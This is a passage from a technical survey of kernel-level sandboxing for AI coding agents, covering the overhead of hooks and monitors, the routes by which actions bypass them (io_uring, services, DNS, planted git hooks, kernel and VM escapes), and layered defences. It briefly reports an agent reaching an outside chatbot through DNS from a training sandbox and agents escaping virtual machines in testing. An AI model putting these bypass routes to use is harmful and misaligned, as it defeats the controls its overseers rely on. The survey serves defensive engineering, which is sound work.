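The Redis result doesn't apply to a policy that lists permitted hosts, because the supervisor then has to send each message for the program. When two sandboxed programs exchanged 256-byte messages, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. A test suite that made 10,000 such exchanges with a database would take about a third of a second longer. Rules that specify only a TCP port avoid this delay, because Landlock enforces them in the kernel.

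Sandlock can also fork many confined copies of a program that has already loaded its data, taking about 530 microseconds per copy. Wang and Zheng attribute most of this time to the ptrace step that registers each new process before it can run. However, they also report that forking was about 30% faster without the callback that requires this step. That would save only about 120 of the 530 microseconds, so most of the time seems to be spent on something else.

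### Whole programs and whole tasks

Programs do other work between system calls, so a hook that triples the time for getpid may barely slow a real program. Researchers have measured the effect on several workloads:

| System | Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Replay of 68 tool actions by an agent | 1.9% more time |
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Building the Linux kernel | 6.5% more time |
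| SysComb, when it can block | Nginx web server | 13.6% longer response time |
| SysComb, when it can block | Redis | About 4% longer response time |
| nexpoline | Nginx | Up to 5.3% fewer requests per second |
| nexpoline | Redis | Up to 7.1% fewer requests per second |
| mbox, which uses seccomp and ptrace | Nginx | 40% fewer requests per second on average |
| Sandlock, static rules | Redis | No measurable loss |
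| AgentBouncer | Bug-fixing task by a live agent | 79% more time |
| AgentSentinel | The same bug-fixing tasks | 356% more time |

The response times for SysComb are 90th percentiles, meaning that 90% of requests were at least that fast.

ActPlane's overhead on the kernel build stayed below 8.4% even with 100 rules. The build is a demanding test because it starts many short programs and reads many files. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower overhead on the agent's tool actions to the pauses while the agent waits for the model. If the replay included those pauses, the hooks slowed the tools themselves by more than 1.9%. The kernel build is therefore a safer guide to the overhead for an agent that spends most of its time compiling and testing.

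Nginx took about 13% longer to respond with SysComb in blocking mode than with seccomp. Its response time was 7.407 milliseconds without a filter, 7.414 with seccomp and 8.411 with SysComb. Rossi and colleagues describe SysComb's overhead as comparable to that of seccomp. They highlight the largest difference in milliseconds, 2.233 for the name server Bind, which is only 0.68% of Bind's response time.

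The average bug-fixing task took 60 seconds without a defence and 108 with AgentBouncer, an increase of 47 seconds when calculated from the unrounded times. AgentSentinel added about 214 seconds and called its model 63.7 times per task, eight times as often as AgentBouncer.

AgentSentinel also costs more to run than AgentBouncer. The agent's own model calls cost $0.0095 per task. AgentBouncer added $0.0036 (38%) to that, and AgentSentinel added $0.0347 (364%). Joos and Pradel chose a small, cheap model, and a more expensive one would raise both added costs.

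The 79% figure for AgentBouncer is high partly because the tasks were short. The same 47 seconds would add only 2.6% to a half-hour task. A longer task would probably need more decisions from the model, though, so the delay might grow too.

### Where AgentBouncer's 47 seconds go

The delay model can be tested on AgentBouncer because Joos and Pradel report both the number of decisions and the total delay. They don't report how long the kernel and the supervisor take, so those times have to be estimated from measurements of other systems.

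1. **Kernel.** A seccomp filter adds about 51 nanoseconds per call, so 28,167 decisions take 1.4 milliseconds. The filter also checks calls that it doesn't send to the supervisor. If there were a hundred times as many calls in total, the filter would add about 0.14 seconds.
2. **Supervisor.** At the minimum of 5 microseconds per decision, the supervisor adds 0.14 seconds. If each decision took 35 microseconds, the time Sandlock's supervisor adds to a network round trip, the total would be about one second.
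3. **Model.** The model makes 7.8 decisions at 3.3 seconds each. Joos and Pradel put the total at 25 seconds, assuming that no two decisions overlap.

| Part | Estimated time | Share of the 47 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Up to 0.14 s | Up to 0.3% |
| Supervisor | 0.14 to 1 s | 0.3% to 2% |
| Model | 25 s | 53% |
| Unexplained | 21 to 22 s | About 45% |

The model's decisions account for only a little over half of the delay, although Joos and Pradel attribute it to them. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest. In their tests, the agent finished 2% faster with AgentSpec than with no defence, and 6% faster with a version of Llama Guard that checks only the initial prompt. That suggests random differences of a few seconds, far fewer than 21. The agent probably didn't take many extra steps either, because its own model calls cost almost the same with AgentBouncer as without it.

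A slow supervisor could account for the missing time if it took about 0.78 milliseconds per decision, over 150 times the minimum for a round trip. That is possible, since AgentBouncer has to translate each system call into its own format and search its caches and profile. The proxy that decrypts web traffic may also add time, as may starting and shutting down AgentBouncer.

If AgentSentinel's model calls also took 3.3 seconds each and ran one after another, they would add 210 seconds, nearly all of its 214-second delay. AgentSentinel doesn't hold system calls or decrypt web traffic, so one of those two steps may cause AgentBouncer's extra time.

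Joos and Pradel suggest using a faster model or adding rules to the profile. A model twice as fast would reduce the delay from 47 seconds to about 34, but a faster supervisor might save more. Developers could find out which to improve by timing AgentBouncer with a profile that allows everything. The model would then have no decisions to make, so any remaining delay would come from the supervisor.

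### Comparing a hook with a model's turn

Zheng and colleagues claim that the total time ActPlane adds to a tool call is five to six orders of magnitude smaller than one model turn, which they put at 2 to 10 seconds. For that to be true, ActPlane could add at most 100 microseconds to a tool call if the turn took 10 seconds, and at most 20 microseconds if it took 2 seconds.

Most shell commands would exceed this figure, according to ActPlane's own measurements. With 32 rules, ActPlane adds 25 microseconds to a fork and 67 to an exec, so starting a program takes 92 microseconds longer, even before the program opens any files.

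A test run involves far more. Suppose it starts three programs and opens 700 files:

| Tool call, with 32 rules | Time ActPlane adds | How many times longer a model's turn takes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file (one open, one write) | 7 µs | 290,000 to 1,500,000 |
| Start one program | 92 µs | 22,000 to 109,000 |
| Run the tests (3 programs, 700 opens) | 4.7 ms | 420 to 2,100 |

The claim holds for a simple file edit made by a process that is already running. In the test run, the hooks add 4.7 milliseconds. A model's turn takes at most about 2,100 times as long as that, so the claimed figure of 100,000 is at least 47 times too high. The practical conclusion still holds, because the delay is at most 0.24% of a model's turn. With 100 rules, the hooks would add about 9 milliseconds to the test run, which is still less than 0.5% of a turn.

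### What the benchmarks leave out

Zheng and colleagues measured ActPlane's overhead with rules that never matched anything. They separately timed one kind of violation, in which a program broke a newly added rule. The median time was 176 microseconds, including starting the program and reporting the violation.

An agent can take much longer to respond to a denial than the hook takes to decide. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if the agent needs one more turn to read the error and choose another command, that turn adds 2 to 10 seconds. ActPlane adds about two seconds in total over 22,000 program starts. A hook that often blocks legitimate work could therefore slow an agent far more than one that decides slowly.

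Benchmarks can also leave out the time that operations spend on hold. Kashyap and colleagues report that Argus takes an average of 21.2 milliseconds to attach to an agent, which it does once per session, and conclude that its overhead is "small enough to be operationally invisible". Argus also stops a process whenever an operation needs approval, sometimes until a language model has decided, but they don't report how long these stops last. If the model took 3.3 seconds per decision, as AgentBouncer's does, ten decisions would add 33 seconds. Argus uses a different model, so its actual delay could be shorter or longer.

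Most published figures are averages or medians, which can hide occasional long waits. In Sandlock's message test, the supervisor added 35 microseconds to the median round trip but 81 microseconds to the 99th percentile, the time that only 1% of round trips exceeded. The tool-call firewall's 99th percentile was 23.1 milliseconds, nearly three times its median.

A long wait can make a program fail even when the hook eventually allows the operation. For example, a test that gives a file operation one second to finish would fail during the 3.3 seconds that AgentBouncer's model took to approve it. In the evaluation, AgentBouncer caused few harmless tool calls to fail or time out, but the agent allowed each call four minutes. Programs with shorter limits might fail more often.

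None of these benchmarks measures how the added time changes when many agents share a machine. Kernel hooks run on whichever processor core makes the system call, so the total time they add should grow roughly in proportion to the number of calls. Requests to a shared supervisor, however, may have to queue. If AgentBouncer's supervisor does need 0.78 milliseconds per decision, one agent keeps it busy for 22 of the 108 seconds that a task takes. If it handled one request at a time, five agents would keep it fully occupied, and the queue would grow during busy periods. At 5 microseconds per decision, it could serve several hundred agents.

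## Which actions the hooks miss, and what stands behind them

A hook can refuse only the operations that reach it. Tests that count successful attacks can't distinguish an operation that never reached the hook from one the hook wrongly allowed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures coverage separately. Its tool, which has the same name, runs a fixed set of actions under a security control and compares the control's log with a separate record from the kernel.

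### Fifteen routes and eight positions

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect. Several involve a *tool server*, a separate program that offers tools to the agent. A *gateway* is a proxy that checks requests on their way to tool servers. The table shows which positions outside the kernel should check each route, and whether a kernel hook should check it.

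| Route | Outside the kernel | In the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A tool that changes only the harness's memory | Harness | Missed |
| 2. A tool inside the harness that uses files or the network directly | None | Checked |
| 3. A program the harness starts | Harness | Checked |
| 4. A direct network connection | A firewall can block it | Checked |
| 5. A request to a local helper program | None | Checked |
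| 6. A call to a tool server over HTTP | Gateway or harness | Checked |
| 7. A call to a tool server through a pipe | Some gateways, or harness | Checked |
| 8. A call to a tool server over another local channel | Some gateways, or harness | Checked |
| 9. A tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends on the set-up | Checked |
| 10. A task passed to another agent | Depends on the set-up | Checked |
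| 11. A job given to a scheduler or container service | None | Depends on the hooks |
| 12. A program that keeps running after the tool call ends | None | Checked |
| 13. Model output that the harness acts on without a tool call | A firewall may block its network use | Checked |
| 14. A request to a tool server that isn't a tool call | Depends on the gateway | Checked |
| 15. A tool server's request to the harness | None | Checked |

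They then compared eight positions for a control. The counts leave out routes that depend on the set-up:

| Position | Routes checked |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 |
| The same gateway, with a firewall against other connections | 1 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 |
| The harness's permission system and a gateway | 5 |
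| A policy engine inside the harness | 5 |
| Hooks in the kernel | 13 |

Five routes (2, 5, 11, 12 and 15) bypass every position outside the kernel, so combining those positions doesn't cover these routes. This classification seems too strict for route 2. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's built-in file tools as an example of that route, but Claude Code can apply permission rules to those tools before the file operation starts.

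Route 1, the only route that the kernel definitely misses, matters little because a tool that takes it has no effect outside the harness. But covering 13 of 15 routes doesn't mean stopping 87% of attacks, since an attacker can choose a route that the hooks miss. The researchers built the list from the routes that actions take in real harnesses and refined it in discussion with two AI models, but a harness with a different design could add routes that aren't on it.

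### What guardscope measured

To test the predictions, guardscope ran 15 actions under each position:

1. It set up the control and tried an action that the policy had to refuse. The test went ahead only if the control refused the action and logged the refusal.
2. A real agent harness replayed the 15 actions. No language model took part, so every run used the same actions.
3. Tracee recorded what reached the kernel, independently of the control.
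4. Guardscope compared the two records. It classed an action as checked if the control had made a decision about it, prevented if something else had blocked it, and bypassed if it had taken effect without a decision.

Seven of the actions were calls to tool servers. The other eight wrote files, read credentials, started programs or used the network directly.

| Position | Seven tool-server calls | Eight other actions |
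|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | HTTP calls checked | All bypassed |
| The same, with a firewall | HTTP calls checked | Two network actions prevented |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | All checked | All bypassed |
| ActPlane, in the kernel | All bypassed | Seven checked |

ActPlane, the eBPF system that tracks labels, therefore checked seven actions and missed eight. It allowed six of the seven and killed the other, a program that was starting. It missed the tool-server calls and a message sent over UDP, a network protocol that doesn't need a connection. Toyoda and colleagues attribute the UDP miss to a documented gap in ActPlane's hooks, but they don't identify the missing hook for the tool-server calls. ActPlane may have missed those calls because it checks network use when a program connects, so a request over a connection that is already open might not trigger a check.

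The researchers conclude that the runs confirmed their predictions for every position. That conclusion is generous for the kernel, because they predicted that kernel hooks would check tool-server calls over both HTTP and pipes, and ActPlane checked none. Their prediction is better read as an upper limit on what kernel hooks could cover.

The harness and ActPlane missed almost opposite sets of actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, all but the UDP message, although nobody ran them together. A gateway added no coverage to the harness's permissions, so a developer choosing a second control would gain more from pairing the harness with ActPlane.

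The ActPlane result comes from a narrow test. ActPlane's eBPF programs loaded on Linux 6.17 in tracepoint mode, in which ActPlane can kill a process but can't refuse an operation beforehand. They failed to load on versions 6.8 and 7.0, although both are newer than the minimum version ActPlane requires. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes (2, 4, 6 and 7), so the predictions for the other 11 routes are untested. An action also counted as checked even if the control made the wrong decision about it.

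### Missing hooks

The simplest kind of gap is an operation that nobody has written a hook for, such as sending the UDP message. Developers can add a hook, as Landlock's developers did for UDP in version 10, but the user then needs a kernel that includes it.

A hook can also miss an action if its rule covers the wrong copy of a file. Many containers use OverlayFS, which combines several directories into one merged view. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a Landlock rule on one of the underlying directories doesn't apply to the merged view, and vice versa. A harness should therefore set its rules on the paths that the agent's code will use.

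Hooks can stop working when the kernel changes. Isovalent, which created Tetragon, lists several ways this happens to kernel probes, which attach to the kernel's internal functions. If kernel developers rename a function, the probe fails to attach and the user gets an error. Other changes are harder to notice because the tool may report that it has attached but receive no events, or it may read the wrong argument and get meaningless data. Datadog, which sells an eBPF security product, reports that seemingly subtle kernel changes can cause "full-blown bypasses or degraded detection coverage".

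An administrator can detect many of these failures by trying a forbidden action before each session, as in guardscope's first step. Testing each hook would be better than running one test for the whole system, because ActPlane blocked a forbidden program but missed the UDP message in the same run.

### Requests through io_uring

With io_uring, a program writes requests into a queue in memory it shares with the kernel. The kernel reads the queue and carries out the requests, so one system call can start many operations, and the program may not need a new call for them.

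Axboe (2026), the maintainer of io_uring, explains in *io_uring cBPF filter support* that seccomp can't filter io_uring operations because their details are in the queue, not in the arguments of a system call. A container that needed filtering therefore had to block the call that creates the queue, which made io_uring unavailable to legitimate programs too. The example policy for running tests blocks that call.

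Linux 7.0 added filters for io_uring itself, according to Thorsten Leemhuis. The manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* describes how they work. A process installs a filter for one kind of operation, and the filter allows or denies each request of that kind. An optional setting denies every kind of operation that has no filter. Child processes inherit the filters and can add stricter ones but can't remove any. The kernel copies a request's arguments before the filter checks them, so the process can't change them between the check and the operation.

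These filters have two limits that matter for an agent. A queue created before the filter stays unfiltered, so the harness has to install the filter before it starts the agent's command. The filter also receives the options for opening a file but not its path, so it can't distinguish a credentials file from a test file, although it can refuse internet sockets. Making that distinction still requires Landlock or an LSM hook, which the kernel runs when it opens the file, however the request arrived.

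Monitoring tools have also had trouble with io_uring. *uringscope* (2026) describes a program that reconstructs every request from kernel tracepoints. It slowed workloads limited by device speed by 0.7% to 9.9%. The program only observes, so an administrator could use it to learn what agents do with io_uring before deciding what to block.

### Work handed to a service

An agent can ask a program that is already running to act for it. For example, a scheduler may run a command later, or a container service may start a new container. These operations still go through the kernel, but the service isn't a descendant of the agent, so rules for the agent's process tree don't apply to it. Toyoda and colleagues therefore describe the kernel's coverage of route 11 as conditional.

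A name server is another such service. Programs use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn host names into addresses, and a local service often forwards their queries to the internet. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent in a training sandbox. The agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter didn't cover.

The simplest remedy is to cut off contact with these services. Landlock can do this for Unix sockets, but its restrictions on abstract sockets and signals allow no exceptions, according to the Linux kernel documentation. If the tests need a database that uses an abstract socket, the harness has to start the database inside the same sandbox as the tests. Landlock also doesn't restrict messages over an abstract socket that was connected before the restrictions took effect, so a harness should close such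 sockets first.

Another remedy is to pass a process's restrictions on to the services it contacts. ContractWarden's network ban spreads through Unix sockets, so a service that receives a message from a restricted process could also receive the ban. That would stop the service from sending the data out, but it could also cut off a service that other users depend on.

Tracekit Box runs each job in a small virtual machine with no network card, so the agent can't make DNS queries. A proxy on the host looks up names for the agent and connects only to addresses the proxy has checked. If a name isn't on the allowed list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

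### Files that a trusted program runs later

Some attacks do their damage after the agent has finished. The agent writes a file it is allowed to write, such as a script in `.git/hooks` or the instructions for a project's automated build, and the user's own software later runs the contents with the user's full access. The hooks on the agent's process tree can all work correctly and still not prevent the damage.

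Bubblewrap can make particular files read-only, but this protects only the locations someone has listed. Tracekit Box instead gives the agent a copy of the project without the `.git` folder. When the job ends, Tracekit Box returns the agent's changes as a patch, and a separate program that the agent can't reach decides whether to accept the changes to each file. Tracekit Box writes nothing to the real project until it has a decision for every file, and changes to sensitive files need the user's explicit consent.

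This closes the route through `.git/hooks`, but a decision about a whole file can miss one harmful line in it. The user will also run the project's ordinary code later. If an agent adds a malicious line to a test and the user accepts the patch, the next test run will execute that line outside the virtual machine. Someone still has to review the code or run it in a sandbox too.

### Permitted operations with harmful content

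A hook may receive an operation, apply its rule correctly and still allow harm, because the harm is in the data. Zheng and colleagues, for example, leave file contents out of ActPlane's scope. Network rules have the same weakness. Ghosh writes that Tracekit Box "decides who the agent may talk to, not what it says". Some permitted hosts also fetch files for their callers, so they can pass data on to hosts the policy doesn't permit.

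One remedy is to inspect the data, as AgentBouncer's decrypting proxy does. Tracekit Box decrypts only some connections, and for the rest it has only the host, port and server name.

Another remedy is to keep valuable data away from the agent. Tracekit Box leaves common credential files out of the agent's copy of the project. If a program needs a key to use a service, the virtual machine contains only a placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in outgoing requests, but only in one specified field and only for the hosts the key is meant for. In the earlier test run, the planted code would have found no cloud credentials to steal.

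That works for keys because the agent needs only the result of using them, but it doesn't work for the project's source code, which the agent has to read. Tracekit Box is also a first version. It passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including refusing to put a key in the wrong field, but those checks test particular functions and don't measure how well it resists an attacker.

### Why hooks can't survive a kernel escape

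All these gaps lead to a policy escape. Seccomp and Landlock can protect against a kernel escape only by blocking access to parts of the kernel that the agent's code doesn't need.

Blocking even one unneeded part of the kernel can be difficult, as a case in Docker (2026) shows. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in a kernel component that Docker's default settings let containers use. Attackers had a working exploit before many Linux distributions had a fix. Docker added a seccomp rule against the component, but programs could also reach it through an older system call, and a seccomp filter couldn't read the arguments that would identify the dangerous requests. Docker therefore blocked the older call entirely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs.

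The next release restored the older call and blocked the component at a security-module hook, which the kernel runs for both calls. Docker also kept the seccomp rule for machines where no such module is active. Docker still advises patching the kernel, since the new rules protect only against code inside containers and don't remove the flaw.

Kernel hooks offer no protection once an attacker controls the kernel. Seccomp filters, Landlock rules and ActPlane's labels are all data in the kernel's memory, so code with kernel privileges can change them. Such code can also read a file without making a system call, so no hook runs. A supervisor in a separate process is no safer, because the kernel controls that process's memory too. Monitors such as Tracee get their records from the same kernel, so they may record nothing unusual.

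The gVisor documentation therefore describes a program confined only by such mechanisms as "only one system call away from host compromise". *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, recommends another layer for agents that run generated code. It names gVisor and Kata Containers as mature options. Kata Containers puts each group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine.

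### What gVisor and microVMs add

Both options put a second kernel between the agent and the machine. GVisor's is an ordinary program called the *Sentry*, which does the work of Linux for the programs in the sandbox:

1. A program makes a system call, and gVisor intercepts it.
2. The Sentry handles the call with its own code. For example, it answers getpid from its own list of processes, without asking the host's kernel.
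3. If the Sentry needs something from the host, it makes a system call of its own. It never passes on the program's call.
4. A strict seccomp filter limits the Sentry's calls. In the usual configuration, the Sentry can't start programs or open network connections on the host. A separate process, the *Gofer*, gives it access to files.

To reach the host, an attacker usually has to exploit a bug in the Sentry and then a bug in Linux. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, a flaw in the Sentry alone isn't enough to escape to the host. The two kernels share no code, so they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits.

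A *microVM* is a virtual machine with only a few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and gives an attacker less to exploit. The agent's programs run on a complete Linux kernel inside it. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS and argues that untrusted code can't reach the host's kernel directly. Even after taking over the inner kernel, an attacker would have to break out through the *virtual machine monitor*, the program on the host that runs the virtual machine.

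That argument is about design, but the protection also depends on the software. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that the host's kernel may simulate some devices for a virtual machine, and the code that does this can be more complex than a simple system call. In 2026 a cyber-capable agent escaped a virtual machine in testing, according to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026).

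Neither layer enforces a policy on how the agent uses its access. If a microVM contains the user's credentials and has an open network connection, planted code can steal them as easily as it could without the microVM. Enforcing such a policy still requires hooks, and the outer layer affects where they should go. With gVisor, many calls never reach the host's kernel and the sandbox's processes don't appear in the host's process list, so a hook in the host's kernel can't follow the agent's process tree. With a microVM, an administrator can load the hooks into the inner kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel can disable them, but still faces any checks at the virtual machine's boundary.

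Neither gVisor nor a microVM reliably stops attacks that infer secrets by measuring the processor's behaviour. gVisor relies on the host's kernel and hardware to defend against them.

### When layers multiply protection

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic for combining layers. If layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

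P = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

This can produce tiny numbers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses an example in which independent measures that each fail 10% of the time bring the chance of total failure down to one in ten billion, which takes ten measures. But a single cause may defeat several layers at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at a particle accelerator, adds a term for this. For two layers,

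P = q_c + (1 − q_c) q₁q₂

where q_c is the probability that a shared cause defeats both layers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each fails when there is no shared cause.

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts against two layers. The numbers are invented for illustration:

| Case | First layer misses | Second layer misses | Shared cause | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 10% | 10% | None | 100 |
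| The same layers with a shared weakness | 10% | 10% | 2% | 298 |
| Better layers, independent | 1% | 1% | None | 1 |
| Better layers with the same shared weakness | 1% | 1% | 2% | 201 |
| A second layer that doesn't address this attack | 10% | 100% | None | 1,000 |

Making both layers ten times better reduces successful attacks a hundredfold if the layers are independent, but only by about a third if they have the shared weakness. The last row covers credential theft in a microVM with an open network connection. The microVM adds no protection against this theft, however well it may block kernel exploits.

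Seccomp, Landlock and ActPlane on one machine all share the same kernel, so against a kernel escape they are closer to one layer of defense than to three. Two separate controls can also share a policy mistake, for example if both allow the same untrustworthy host.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), Chenglin Yang tested the independence assumption on checks of agents' tool calls, using 560 actions that a defence should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

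| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the model failed almost independently, but about half of the actions that one model missed also got past the other. In the two-layer formula, the figures for the two models correspond to a shared cause that makes both miss just under 5% of harmful actions, which would account for more than 90% of their joint misses. The models may have a flaw in common, or some actions may be hard for any model to recognise as harmful. Yang's data can't separate the two explanations.

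A layer's accuracy when tested alone was a poor predictor of how much it added to the other layers. An extra set of rules cut the share of harmful actions that the fixed rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but it caught nothing that three models together had missed. If a model already judges an agent's system calls, a second model is therefore likely to add less than a fixed kernel rule that protects the credentials file.

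Yang tested checks on the text of tool calls, so the percentages don't apply to kernel hooks. The rules and models failed almost independently on some data, but the rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions they weren't written for, and their failures there overlapped more with the models'. No attacker adapted to the defences in these tests. A real attacker could look for actions that every layer misses, and multiplying the layers' average miss rates would then understate the risk.
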